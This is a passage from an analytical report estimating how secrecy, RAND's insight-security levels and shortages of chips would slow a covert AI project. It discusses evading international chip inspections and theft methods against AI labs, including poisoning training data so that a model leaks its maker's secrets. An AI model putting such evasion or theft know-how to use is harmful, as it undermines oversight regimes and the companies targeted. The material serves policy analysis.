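| Free use of Celera's genes | 20–30% of later research and products | 25–43% |
| Enemy research, for American biochemists | 33% of papers | About 50% |
| Enemy research, for Italian physicists | 55% of papers | About 120% |
| Freedom to publish, for wartime contractors | No detectable loss of citations | None detected |

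Given these figures, it is reasonable to expect research to take 20 to 50% longer when researchers lose easy access to important work by others. Applying that range to compartments inside a program is only a guess by analogy. The delay could be close to zero if people can easily get exceptions, as the contractors could. It could also exceed 50% if compartments cut researchers off from the few results that matter most, and the example of the Italian physicists suggests that the time needed could even double in an extreme case.

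None of the studies found a loss large enough to support the claim that compartmentalization by itself makes research three or more times slower. They also do not support the claim that it speeds up a project. The partly connected groups in Montpellier found better remedies, but only after trailing the connected groups for the first half of the game, and a secret program in a race may not have time to catch up.

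## Secrecy inside AI companies and what stricter levels would require

The natural experiments in the previous section cut researchers off from other organizations. Leading AI companies have begun to divide their own staff, which is closer to what weapons programs did. No company has published how much this slows its research, so the evidence is mostly employees' complaints and experts' opinions. In late 2026, an American spy agency asked several companies to stop one kind of research and considered limiting who could resume it.

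### OpenAI's tents

In July 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had overhauled its internal security. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025) summarizes the report and describes a system called "tenting". Employees could see a project's code and data, or join conversations about it, only if the company had cleared them for that project. OpenAI developed its o1 model this way in 2024, under the code name Strawberry. According to McKay's *Inside OpenAI's Security Lockdown*, only people cleared for Strawberry could discuss it in shared parts of the office.

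OpenAI also put fingerprint scanners on some doors and kept its most sensitive technology on computers that never connect to the internet. The scanners delay a researcher by a few seconds, but a tent can keep the researcher from ever learning what a colleague has found.

SiliconANGLE reports that the tents slowed development and made it harder for teams to work together, but gives no figure. One person told the Financial Times that "you either had everything or nothing." An engineer who could fix one problem in a secret project would then have to learn all of the project's secrets or stay out. The same person said that OpenAI later told more people the particular things they needed to know, but not the rest. This loosened the rules for those people but divided the information more finely. The original rule's all-or-nothing design may therefore have caused as much trouble as its strictness.

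Both accounts rely on the same newspaper report, whose sources were anonymous. People who dislike a rule are more likely to complain to a reporter, and their complaints don't show whether the rules slowed work by 5% or 50%. OpenAI still finished o1 under these rules, perhaps because the tent included most of the people the project needed, as the Skunk Works did.

The tents also could not have stopped the event that led OpenAI to tighten its security. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a rival model, and OpenAI accused DeepSeek of distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. A person quoted in OODA Loop's *OpenAI clamps down on security after foreign spying threats* said the episode made OpenAI "much more rigorous". Distillation requires only the answers a model gives its users, so dividing the staff does not prevent it.

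o1 was one of a new type of model, called reasoning models, that work through a problem at length before answering. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a study for the research organization RAND, gives the concept of reasoning models as an example of an idea that outsiders can easily notice and reverse-engineer. Once o1 was on sale, the tent could still protect the details of how OpenAI had trained it, but no longer the basic idea.

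### Fewer people and fewer papers

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argued for compartmentalization in a 2023 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast. He said that some secrets of training a model are as short as a one-line equation, and that the best protection is to limit how many people know them. He guaranteed that a company of 1,000 people who all know every secret has both a leaker and a spy.

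Arithmetic supports Amodei. Suppose each person who knows a secret has a 0.2% chance of leaking it each year. If 1,000 people know it, the chance of at least one leak that year is 1 − 0.998¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 86%. If only 50 people know it, the chance is about 10%. Amodei did not say what the other 950 people would lose by not knowing. He also admitted that a state could steal Anthropic's models if it made this a top priority.

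Companies have reason to worry about insiders, people they have already hired and given access to their systems. McKay cites the case of Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer whom US prosecutors charged with stealing AI trade secrets for Chinese companies.

AI companies have also become more guarded with outsiders, in a field that developed through open research. Two of the ideas that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues use to show how valuable a secret can be were never secret for long. In 2017, researchers published both the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and a method for training models on people's judgments of their answers. Amodei coauthored the paper on the training method. By 2023 he was recommending that companies keep such ideas even from most of their own employees.

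Holding back papers is only external secrecy, though. A company could publish nothing and still let all its researchers read one another's notes.

### Why ideas are harder to guard than models

A trained AI model is a very large file of numbers, called its weights. A company can keep this file on a few servers and forbid anyone to copy it to a laptop. This makes many kinds of theft impossible, and an earlier RAND framework for protecting weights includes this rule at the second of its five levels.

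An algorithmic insight is a technique or design know-how that improves AI systems or makes them cheaper to train or run. Examples include a new way to select training data, a method for improving a model after its main training, and a trick for running it faster. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that the same insight can exist in code, in documents, on a whiteboard and in people's memories. Securing the code therefore does not protect the insight if someone describes it to an outsider.

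How hard an insight is to protect depends partly on how complex it is, how many people need it for their work, where it is recorded, and whether outsiders can work it out from the finished product. A training system of tens of thousands of lines of code is hard to memorize, but some of the most valuable ideas are short. Experts RAND consulted said an overheard phone call could give away the transformer's central idea.

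Such ideas are valuable. From 2012 to 2023, better techniques halved the computing power language models needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months. If a company kept two years of progress at that rate, or three halvings, entirely to itself, a rival would need eight times as much computing power to match it. In practice rivals make their own discoveries, so the advantage is smaller and may last only weeks.

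A thief can use a model as soon as he has its weights. Using a stolen insight takes chips, data and skilled engineers, but the thief can then apply it to every later model. An insight is therefore worth most to another leading developer, or to a state that can pass it to one.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 ways to steal insights. They took 38 from the earlier work on weights and added six. With the new methods, a thief can question a former employee, steer a conversation with a current one, look over someone's shoulder, watch or listen from inside or outside the building, or tamper with training data so that a model later reveals its maker's secrets. The experts worried most about spies who work through people.

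Protecting ideas hurts research productivity more than protecting files does. A company can protect a file without much changing how its researchers talk to each other, but to protect an idea it has to restrict their conversations. It also has to restrict its software, because an AI coding assistant that can read all of the company's code might reveal one team's secrets to someone on another team who asks an innocent question.

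### RAND's five levels

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues define five insight security levels, or ISLs, each designed to stop a stronger attacker than the one below. They describe what a company would probably have to do if it had already decided to protect a particular idea from a particular kind of attacker, but they don't recommend a level. Each level includes everything in the levels below it.

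| Level | Attacker it should stop | How the company divides information | What else it asks of staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISL1 | One amateur with a few days and $1,000 | No division | Ordinary computer security |
| ISL2 | One professional with several weeks and $10,000 | Managers share sensitive work only with teams that need it | Security training, approved channels for sensitive messages, exit procedures |
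| ISL3 | Ten professionals with several months and $1 million, or a disloyal employee | Formal compartments with code words, access lists and separate nondisclosure agreements | Background screening, spot checks, no personal devices for research, software that looks for unusual behavior |
| ISL4 | 100 specialists with a year, $10 million and a state's help | Separate encryption keys for each compartment, and two people to open the most sensitive material | Searches on leaving, approval for foreign travel, disclosure of risky relationships, review of papers and social media posts |
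| ISL5 | 1,000 specialists with years, $1 billion and a state's help | Separate sealed buildings, with each person in one top compartment | Government-style clearances, no remote work, travel restrictions, possibly living on site |

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect ISL1 and ISL2 to be little burden, and think many leading developers may already meet them. ISL3 would noticeably limit daily work, although security-conscious companies in fields such as defense contracting already accept similar limits. ISL4 and ISL5 would probably change how the whole organization operates.

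OpenAI's tents resemble the formal compartments of ISL3, and its fingerprint scanners and offline computers resemble measures that first appear at ISL4. That doesn't put OpenAI at ISL4, because the levels are cumulative and the press accounts don't mention the bag searches or relationship reports that ISL4 also requires.

At ISL4, people who work with sensitive ideas could not use AI coding assistants that run on another company's servers. A leading AI company could run its own models on its own machines instead, but a smaller one might lose a useful tool. ISL4 also requires people in powerful positions to take vacations and rotate between duties, so that a replacement might notice misconduct. A research group would have to manage without its most knowledgeable member for a while, but it would also have a second person who understood the work.

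The most damaging rule would probably be the one at ISL5 that bars people in the most sensitive compartments from having access to others. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call this particularly challenging for AI research, because researchers often need to combine ideas from several areas. If a company applied the rule to everyone, it would have nobody like Khariton at Arzamas-16, who knew enough to connect one group's result with another group's problem. The company would probably have to exempt at least a research director, who would then be the most valuable target for a spy.

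At ISL5 the company also could not relax its restrictions in an emergency, even if its systems were down. The secret programs described earlier relied heavily on exceptions, such as Feynman's safety talk at Oak Ridge. A company that followed ISL5 strictly would lose much of this flexibility, although approved summaries could still pass between its compartments.

No company could adopt ISL5 quickly. Shielded buildings can take years to construct and get approved, and staff would need vetting that might require the government's help. A company would therefore have to start before it faced a top-priority operation by a foreign state.

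### One question at each level

To show how the levels would work, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues invent a company whose training team has developed an unusually efficient recipe for training models. Dr. Chen works on a different team, which chooses the training data. Before her team decides what to prioritize, she needs to know how the recipe's efficiency depends on the data mix.

If the company has no rules, Dr. Chen asks a colleague in a chat message. The colleague pastes the whole recipe into a channel that dozens of people can read, and she saves a copy on her laptop. At ISL1 the company has secured its accounts and logs its messages, but Dr. Chen can still open the training team's files and read the recipe. So can every other employee, and anyone who steals an employee's password.

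At ISL2 she has to ask her manager, who asks the head of the training team. The team head sends her a summary of how efficiency varies with the data, but keeps the recipe within the team.

At ISL3, the training team's compartment is code-named ALPINE and hers is SUMMIT. The head of ALPINE has to authorize the exchange, and an ALPINE researcher writes a summary that leaves out the techniques. The summary goes through a channel that records every transfer. Because ALPINE has never sent SUMMIT anything before, the monitoring software raises an alert, which someone presumably has to check.

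At ISL4, two people from ALPINE must approve the request. The company puts a hidden mark in Dr. Chen's copy of the summary so it can trace a leak to her. More than one person then controls the transfer while a special system re-encrypts the summary from ALPINE's keys to SUMMIT's. If she uses the summary in her own document, the software also restricts where she can send that document.

At ISL5, Dr. Chen doesn't even know who works in ALPINE. She sends her question to an administrative office whose staff are allowed to know that she made a request but not to see its technical content. Two ALPINE researchers write the summary in their sealed building, and a security officer reviews it. Two people then carry it on a storage device to a handoff point, and someone checks the device's contents on arrival and wipes it.

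Brass-Gershovich and colleagues don't count the people or steps. The counts below treat each role as a separate person and assume that ISL4's approvals and markings also apply at ISL5.

| Level | People involved | Steps | What Dr. Chen learns | What a thief with her account gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rules | 2 | 2 | The whole recipe | The whole recipe |
| ISL1 | 2 | 2 | The whole recipe | The whole recipe |
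| ISL2 | 3 | 3 | A summary | Her team's files and the summary |
| ISL3 | 4 | 5 | A summary without the techniques | The same, but further requests may raise alerts |
| ISL4 | 7 | 6 | The same | The same, in a copy that the company can trace |
| ISL5 | 9 | 9 | The same | The same, with no electronic route to ALPINE |

The nine people at ISL5 are Dr. Chen, an administrator, two approvers, two writers, a security officer and two couriers. If the two writers also approved the request and carried the device, five would be enough.

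Dr. Chen loses most of the information at ISL2, where she gets a summary instead of the recipe. At higher levels she learns about as much, but answering her involves more people and takes longer. For questions like hers, the main effect of moving from ISL2 to ISL5 would therefore be delay, which a company could reduce by hiring more security staff or writing summaries in advance.

In the example, Dr. Chen asks one clear question and gets a useful answer, but real research questions often change once the first answer arrives. Suppose she needs three exchanges, and each takes an hour by chat or two weeks between sealed buildings. She would finish the same day by chat and after six weeks between buildings. Her team would lose less than six weeks if it had other useful work, and more if it spent the time collecting the wrong data.

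She also has to know what to ask. If she could read the whole recipe, she might notice that one step works badly with a kind of data her team is about to buy. The ALPINE researcher who writes the summary knows about that step but probably not about the purchase. Segrè found the same problem at Oak Ridge, where neither group knew enough to ask the other the right question. The problem starts at ISL2, whose rules Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consider light.

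### What the experts agreed on

RAND based the levels partly on a workshop in San Francisco in May 2025. Ten experts attended, ten others contributed separately, and the researchers also interviewed eight experts. The participant list has only one person under AI research, compared with four under security engineering, four under security leadership and three under spying through people, though some had more than one specialty.

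The experts judged which attacks were feasible for each kind of attacker and how well the defenses would work. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues compared the two sets of answers to find levels that were too weak or too strong. This was a sensible way to set security levels, but it did not measure how those levels affect research. They did not time a project at ISL2 and then at ISL4, or ask a team how many of its discoveries had depended on talking to another team.

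The experts largely agreed on the basic measures and agreed that protecting ideas requires compartmentalization. They disagreed about expensive physical protection, such as soundproof rooms and shielding against radio signals. People from the intelligence world mostly considered it essential, while some from ordinary computer security doubted it was necessary or worth the money.

Those who wanted strong security and those who stressed its drawbacks also disagreed about rules that would interfere with research. Both sides accepted most of the same facts, and they generally agreed that security was needed and that strong security would have serious drawbacks. They disagreed about whether the protection was worth those drawbacks in a particular organization.

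Security specialists have little reason to exaggerate the harm their own measures do, so their admission is fairly good evidence that ISL4 and ISL5 would do significant harm. It doesn't show how much, and a group with only one AI researcher on its list was poorly placed to estimate that.

People who agree on the costs of compartments can still disagree about what to do. Suppose, as an invented example, that strict compartments cut by 20 percentage points the chance that a rival steals a $300 million recipe, which makes them worth $60 million to the company. If they also delay its next model by a month, and a month is worth $100 million, the company loses by adopting them. But if the thief would use the recipe to build a dangerous weapon, most of the harm would fall on people outside the company, so a government might want stricter rules than the company would choose for itself.

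### The NSA and cryptography research

The American government faced a choice of this kind in 2026. The National Security Agency (NSA) breaks foreign codes and helps protect American ones. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the government they were progressing unexpectedly fast on mathematics that could help break encryption. The companies had not broken it, but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. The government asked them to pause, partly because officials feared China could steal the work.

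*US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters report reprinted by Geo News, cites two anonymous sources who said that all three companies had paused their work, Anthropic in October and Google in November. VandeHei was less sure that all of them had complied.

The NSA also asked OpenAI and Anthropic to confine any further cryptography research to a small, dedicated team that coordinated closely with the agency, according to a New York Times report summarized in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026). Reuters' sources said the agency was considering requiring people in the AI industry to hold government clearances for sensitive cryptography work, and that it wanted to see significant code-breaking results first. Reuters could not establish whether these would become formal rules.

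One source told Reuters that Anthropic had lost nearly two months to the pause, and that some estimates put Chinese AI models only 90 days behind American ones. This comparison overstates the loss, because the 90 days refers to AI models in general, while the pause applied to cryptography research and Anthropic could continue its other work.

The two months are also weak evidence of what compartmentalization costs, because the work had stopped, whereas a small cleared team could keep working. If that team had all the mathematicians and computing power it needed, it might lose little. But it would lose help from colleagues without clearances, and the rest of the company would lose whatever it might have learned from the team's methods.

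Clearances could also exclude people already doing the work. According to Geo News, some non-American cryptographers faced the prospect that the government would classify their own research and forbid them to read it. Companies would have to seek exemptions for foreign experts or restrict important research to American staff.

Something similar had already happened at Anthropic in June 2026, when the government barred all foreign nationals from using two of the company's new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Fortune (2026) reports that the order covered Anthropic's own noncitizen employees. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic said it had to disable both models for every customer to comply. It believed the government was worried about a way around one model's safeguards, and it called the order a misunderstanding.

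RAND's ISL5 includes a nationality rule that lets only people cleared by a single country access certain ideas. Unlike a need-to-know rule, this can exclude the person who needs the information most, so it may harm research more for the same number of people excluded. It would be especially damaging for AI companies, which employ experts from all over the world.

It is also unclear how long the secrets would last. OpenAI and Anthropic said in a joint statement that their researchers had independently discovered mathematical weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet. If two companies found such weaknesses separately, a third probably could too, as happened with the fission measurements of 1939. The security expert Christopher Soghoian told Reuters that the NSA's effort would fail because foreign companies would do the research that Americans could not.

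Soghoian is probably right that the NSA can't keep the mathematics secret for long, but even a short delay could be useful. The weaknesses do not affect the newer encryption standards designed to withstand quantum computers, and a delay would give banks and software companies more time to switch to them. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the government was right to decide "who sees what when" in this research. His argument was about national security, and it could be right even if the restrictions slow the work considerably.

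### Guarding ideas and hiding a project

OpenAI and Anthropic recruit publicly and sell their models to millions of people, so it's no secret that they build AI. Their compartments protect particular methods from theft, and RAND's levels have the same purpose. Even at ISL5, a company could tell its government what it was building and ask for help with clearances and secure buildings.

The cryptography research was slightly closer to being concealed, because the companies and the government kept their discussions about it private for months. But the NSA knew about the work and helped restrict it. A covert project would have to hide its work from the authorities, and some of RAND's measures would make this harder.

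The clearest example is the records a company keeps from ISL3 up, which list every person allowed into each compartment and log what passes between compartments. These records help the company catch a thief, but they would also give inspectors a map of the whole project, like the documents inspectors found in Iraq in 1991. A covert project could keep fewer records, but it would then have more trouble identifying which employee had leaked.

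RAND's second level also includes ways for employees to report wrongdoing and protection for those who do. This makes sense for a lawful company, which would rather learn of a problem from its staff than from the press. A covert project could not safely let employees report to anyone outside it.

The sealed buildings of ISL5 would also be hard to hide. A known company can build a guarded, shielded site and explain that it is protecting trade secrets. A covert project would need a false explanation for the building, the unusual equipment and perhaps the staff housing. An existing company with secure buildings could more easily hide the forbidden work among its ordinary secrets.

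In RAND's example, Dr. Chen doesn't know the recipe, but she does know that her company is training a model and what the model is for. If the model were illegal, her managers might tell her that it was an ordinary product for customers. She would then choose data to suit that product, and the data could be wrong for the model they were really building. To get good work from her, they would have to tell her the truth, which would make her one more person who could report them.

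## How far a hidden AI project would fall behind

A covert AI project would probably have less information and fewer chips than an open one, because compartmentalization would limit what its staff could learn from each other and inspectors at known data centers would limit how much computing it could use. Rough estimates suggest that the shortage of computing would usually slow the project more than the lack of information. But even a project that was slowed a lot might succeed if its rivals had agreed to stop.

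### A simple estimate for compartments

Suppose a share *f* of a project's work needs information from another compartment, and this work takes *k* times as long as it would if people could just ask each other. The remaining 1 − *f* takes the normal time. The project then takes (1 − *f*) + *fk*, or 1 + *f*(*k* − 1), times as long as it would without compartments. The values in this table are illustrations, not measurements.

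| Share of work that needs another compartment (*f*) | How long that work takes (*k*) | How long the project takes | A project that would otherwise take 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2 times as long | 1.1 times as long | About 26 months |
| 20% | 3 times as long | 1.4 times as long | About 34 months |
| 40% | 5 times as long | 2.6 times as long | About 62 months |

The penalty can stay small even when answers arrive very slowly, as long as few people need them (a low *f*). The Skunk Works kept *f* low by putting a complete team inside one compartment. By their own account, the builders of the Navy's A-12 had a high *f* because people in other programs already knew much of what they needed.

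Nobody has published a measurement of either input at an AI company. The best evidence for *k* comes from Feynman's computing group, which worked perhaps two to four and a half times as fast after its members learned what their calculations were for. Some of that gain had other causes, and punching cards is a poor model for AI research.

There is even less evidence for *f*. A company could estimate it by counting how often its researchers open another team's files or ask another team a question. That count would probably be too low, because it would miss questions people didn't know to ask.

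The studies of restricted information suggest that research would take 1.2 to 1.5 times as long, and the middle row of the table is in that range. This supports the result but not the inputs, because very different inputs can give the same result. If only 5% of the work needed outside information but took nine times as long, the project would also take 1.4 times as long. The bottom row shows a greater slowdown than any in those studies, including that of the Italian physicists, whose work would have taken about 2.2 times as long.

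The formula treats a project as a single sequence of tasks. A researcher who is waiting for an answer can often do other useful work, which makes the penalty smaller, but the penalty grows if other people are waiting for that researcher. The formula also leaves out mistakes that nobody catches, such as those involving the uranium containers at Oak Ridge, and months spent on an approach that another team already knows is hopeless.

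Vetting new hires can delay a secret project whether or not it is compartmentalized. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* notes that a standard US government background check can take months or years. If vetting delayed a 24-month project by six months, and compartments made the work itself take 1.4 times as long, the project would take about 40 months, or 1.65 times its original length. Vetting staff while builders were still preparing the site would reduce the delay.

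Secrecy might also have a benefit that the formula can't represent. Joseph and Poznansky argue that secrecy lets researchers test ideas that managers would reject. If so, a covert project might try a promising method that an open one would not. This is less likely to help a project whose leaders have already accepted the risk of breaking an agreement, since they have little reason to refuse a bold experiment.

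### The shortage of computing

The most detailed public estimate of a covert project's computing comes from the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that writes scenarios about advanced AI. Its *AI 2040: Plan A*, released on July 9, 2026, is described in Axios' *First look* (2026) as a proposal to delay superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, until 2040. In the scenario, the United States and China put nearly all AI chips in data centers that both countries can inspect. The nonprofit therefore had to estimate how much a country could do with chips the inspectors missed.

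The AI Futures Project's *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work* estimates, with 80% confidence, that a competent Chinese effort could divert between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation. The median estimate is the equivalent of 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips, before accounting for the chance that somebody discovers the project later.

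Past smuggling suggests this amount is plausible. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025. Its median estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of China's total AI computing power. Indictments and investigative reporting account for nearly 300,000. However, Chinese companies presumably use many of these chips for ordinary business, so no single project controls them. An agreement like the one in Plan A would also bring much closer inspection than US export controls do.

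The AI Futures Project's best guess is that a tenfold cut in research computing would make an AI-driven takeoff about six times slower, with an 80% interval of 3.5 to 8. A takeoff here means the period of very fast progress after AI systems take over most AI research. Research computing includes the chips used to run experiments, run automated researchers and train the final models.

Right after the cut, progress falls to a tenth of its former speed, but it partly recovers as better software lets the remaining chips do more. If a project makes the same cut in all three uses of computing, the slowdown in the model settles at a factor of about 10 to the power (ε + β)/(1 + β).

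In this formula, ε measures how strongly research effort depends on computing. A tenth of the computing supports a tenth of the effort if ε is 1, and about a third if ε is 0.5. β measures how quickly improvements get harder to find as the software gets better. With the invented values ε = 0.5 and β = 1, the project slows by a factor of 10 to the power 0.75, or about 5.6. If improvements never got harder to find (β = 0), the factor would be about 3.2. If they quickly got much harder to find, it would approach 10, because the project could no longer make up for its missing chips with better software.

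The sixfold figure comes from a model, and nobody has tested it by taking chips away from a company. The AI Futures Project says most of the uncertainty comes from not knowing how fast software is improving now. It polled AI researchers to estimate another important input, how much software progress depends on experiments. It also says members of its team had different intuitions about covert projects.

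A covert project could have much less than a tenth of its rivals' computing. In the scenario, the world has about 200 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2029, and about half of them do AI research. A project with 1.5 million would have about one sixty-seventh of that research computing. If the relationship behind the sixfold guess held for larger cuts, it would be about 26 times slower than a project using all of the world's research computing, or roughly 10 to 45 times slower using the ends of the 80% interval. But a single rival would have only part of that total, and the covert project would be seven or eight times slower than a company with a fifth of it.

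These rough figures fit the conclusion Scott Alexander describes in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). He writes that inspectors could find 98.5% of existing chips, and a project using the other 1.5% would need more than a decade to reach an AI-driven takeoff and a decisive advantage. His 1.5% is near the top of the AI Futures Project's range for diverted computing, so he is describing an unusually successful diversion. He also wrote some of the scenario's text, so his account is not an independent check.

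Even the largest slowdown from compartments in the table, a factor of 2.6, is below the bottom of the interval for a tenfold cut in computing. The same relationship implies that a project taking 1.4 times as long because of compartments is about as badly off as one that loses 35% of its research computing, and that a slowdown by a factor of 2.6 is like losing about 70%.

The sixfold figure does not account for secrecy among the staff. The calculation includes human and AI labor as research inputs but gives them little weight, because it treats computing as the main bottleneck. The effect of compartments therefore has to be guessed separately. If compartments caused a 1.4-fold delay and both slowdowns applied in full, a project with a tenth of the computing would be 8.4 times slower (1.4 × 6).

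The penalties from compartmentalization and from scarce chips might overlap. A researcher who waits two weeks for an answer loses no time if the next free chips are also two weeks away. But compartmentalized teams sometimes repeat each other's experiments, which does more harm when computing is scarce. Compartmentalization would be the larger penalty for a project with plenty of chips, such as one that a big company ran in its own data centers under a weak inspection system.

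### What a small project could discover

The estimates above assume that AI research needs a great deal of computing, but researchers disagree about how much. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogs the innovations behind two advanced models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. According to Scher's summary, developers used the equivalent of fewer than eight H100 chips for about half of these innovations. Barnett concludes that limits on computing alone would probably not slow the discovery of new techniques dramatically. A covert project with even 100,000 H100s could run thousands of experiments of that size at once.

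But half of the innovations may account for much less than half of the progress. MIT FutureTech's *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI* reports that most of the innovations its researchers tested gave small savings that did not grow with model size. When the results are extrapolated to 2025, these innovations account for less than 10% of the total improvement. Most of the gains in training efficiency over the past decade came from techniques that save more as developers use more computing. A covert project could use those techniques too, but it would benefit less from them.

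A small project would also have trouble telling good ideas from bad ones. Scher cites industry researchers who say many ideas work well in small experiments but disappoint in large ones. Suppose ten ideas look promising on eight chips, and only two work at full scale. A large company can test all ten, but a project that can run only one large test has an 80% chance of picking an idea that fails, if it has no other way to choose. Compartments would make this worse, because the person who remembers why a similar idea failed may be in another group.

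In a reply to *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* on the forum LessWrong, a reader disputes the importance of scale. The reader says the three largest advances in that article all began as tiny experiments that would take about an hour on one H100. The three are the transformer, a way to use only part of a model at a time, and a way to make models cheaper to run.

The reader's claim is compatible with MIT FutureTech's finding, because a technique can take little compute to discover and still improve mainly large models. The transformer's inventors didn't need a modern data center, but companies that have one get more out of their invention. A covert project might therefore find the next such idea first and still be unable to use it to build the most capable model.

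DeepSeek shows how well a developer can do with limited computing. According to Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, the final training run for DeepSeek-V3 took 2.788 million chip-hours, compared with 30.84 million for a version of Llama 3 on more powerful chips. DeepSeek made up much of the difference with better techniques, but the most useful ones work best at large scale. The figures also leave out the experiments before the final run. DeepSeek could read other companies' research, hire openly and publish its results, so its success is only weak evidence about what a hidden team could do.

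Scher concludes that nobody has publicly established how far computing power limits AI research. If it limits research less than the AI Futures Project thinks, a covert project would lose less from having few chips, and compartmentalization would account for a larger share of its total disadvantage. A more efficient way for AI to learn would have the same effect. One critic of Plan A expects researchers to find a method that could produce superhuman AI on modest hardware, in which case strict inspection of large data centers would come too late.

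A covert project would also have a limited choice of staff. Scher estimates that only thousands to tens of thousands of people have skills relevant to developing the most advanced AI. He guesses that worldwide effort would fall to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level if a ban made the research a crime, though he calls this figure speculative. A government could still recruit people for a project it approved of, but some of the best would probably refuse, and those who agreed would need to learn a lot from one another.

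### Racing rivals and paused rivals

The consequences of a delay depend on whether rivals are still working. In July 2026, *AI 2040: Is It Actually a Deal?*, a critique of Plan A, put the American lead over China in AI at perhaps eight months. Suppose a leading developer needs 24 more months to reach some goal and its closest rival needs 32. If the leader hides its work and takes 1.4 times as long, it will need about 34 months and finish second, even if the rival doesn't speed up.

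Now suppose the rival obeys an agreement to stop, while a developer eight months behind secretly continues. If its work takes 1.4 times as long as normal, the developer catches up in about 11 months and then moves ahead. It makes almost nine months of progress each year, while everyone else makes none. The table compares the two situations for several penalties, with all leads given in months of work at the normal pace.

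| Cause of the delay | How long the work takes | Racing: months of work before an 8-month lead is gone | Paused rivals: months needed to make up an 8-month deficit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light compartments | 1.1 times as long | 80 | 9 |
| Moderate compartments | 1.4 times as long | 20 | 11 |
| Heavy compartments | 2.6 times as long | 5 | 21 |
| A tenth of the computing | 6 times as long | Less than 2 | 48 |
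| A tenth of the computing and moderate compartments | 8.4 times as long | About 1 | 67 |

In a race, the leader has much time left only if its compartments are light. If rivals pause, even the slowest project in the table catches up in less than six years, provided the pause lasts that long and nobody discovers the project first. Friedman reports in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that Plan A's authors see about a 48% chance that their agreement would collapse or become seriously impaired within ten years. If that risk were the same every year, it would be a little over 6% a year, and the agreement would have about a 70% chance of lasting the 67 months that the slowest project needs.

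Plan A falls between a race and a pause because it slows rivals down without stopping them for good. In the scenario, superintelligence arrives in 2040 with an agreement, instead of 2030 without one. If the slowdown began at the start of 2029, work that would have taken one or two years would take about 11, so rivals would progress about 5 to 11 times more slowly. A covert project would gain on them only if its own slowdown were smaller. It might roughly keep up with a tenth of the computing power, but with one sixty-seventh it would probably fall further behind every year. A 1.4-fold delay from compartmentalization would matter most to a project that was otherwise progressing about as fast as its rivals.

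The AI Futures Project estimates that a covert project in this scenario has less than a 10% chance of both staying hidden and progressing fast enough to win, and concludes that it would not be worth starting. This is a version of self-limiting concealment, but it relies mainly on the shortage of chips and the risk of discovery, and hardly at all on compartments. The conclusion also depends on how much a government would gain by succeeding. A government that expected a decisive advantage over its rivals might accept a 5% chance of success, unless the punishment for getting caught was severe. In Plan A it would be severe, because each side could destroy the other's data centers.

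One reader objected that China might regard slowing the United States as a victory even if its own covert project failed. But China could get that benefit by signing the agreement and obeying it, since the agreement would slow the United States either way. A better argument for cheating is that a covert project would be insurance in case the agreement collapsed.

Suppose a covert project works 8.4 times more slowly than normal during a complete pause that lasts five years. It would gain about seven months of normal progress. When the pause ends, its government could move the new techniques to its large, formerly inspected data centers and continue at full speed. Seven months is almost as long as the United States' lead over China in 2026, so a project far too slow to win on its own could still have been worth starting.

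The AI Futures Project made a similar distinction in an online discussion of the scenario. It said a covert project with 100,000 chips would gain little strategic advantage under Plan A, because lawful projects would keep advancing, but might gain one under an indefinite halt. In that case, by 2040 the project could have improved its algorithms by a factor of 10 to 100 and be only a few years from automating AI research. The group was not confident of this and said the answer was not obvious from its model.

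A participant who favored the halt disagreed. He thought spies would probably discover the project. He also thought most chips break after about five years of use, so a project that couldn't replace them would lose computing power. If a fifth of the chips failed each year, a project that started with 100,000 would have about 33,000 after five years. He added that in a world with few chips and robots, even a very capable hidden AI would have little to work with. These are reasonable objections to the idea that a slow project eventually wins if everyone else waits. The penalty from scarce computing can grow over time, but the table holds it constant.

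### Copying what others discover

A covert project could copy some of its rivals' advances instead of making them all itself. RAND reports that better techniques halve the computing needed for a given result about every eight months. At that rate, a project with a tenth as many chips as its rivals would need about 27 months of improvements to make up the difference. If it could copy everything its rivals discovered, it would stay about 27 months behind them. If it copied nothing and worked six times more slowly than they did, it would fall further behind every month.

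With one sixty-seventh of the computing, the lag would be about four years. Both figures assume the gap in computing stays the same, but rivals in an open race would keep buying chips. The figures probably also understate the smaller project's lag, because the most valuable techniques work best with large amounts of computing.

Copying saves the most time for the slowest projects. If an ordinary developer would need six months to discover a set of techniques, copying them would save a little over eight months for a hidden project that works 1.4 times more slowly, and more than four years for one that works 8.4 times more slowly. This weakens the argument that concealment limits itself, because the slowdown applies only to advances the project has to make on its own. The project would save less time if compartments kept the techniques from people who could use them, though a leader with full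 access could still steer colleagues toward the right problems, as Igor Kurchatov did in the Soviet bomb project.

Lawful developers can help a cheater without meaning to. Plan A requires AI companies to publish their research, partly so that other countries can see whether it is dangerous. In its scenario, a Chinese company finds early signs of a way for AI systems to keep learning on the job. Plan A says such a breakthrough would be "a huge gift" to any covert projects.

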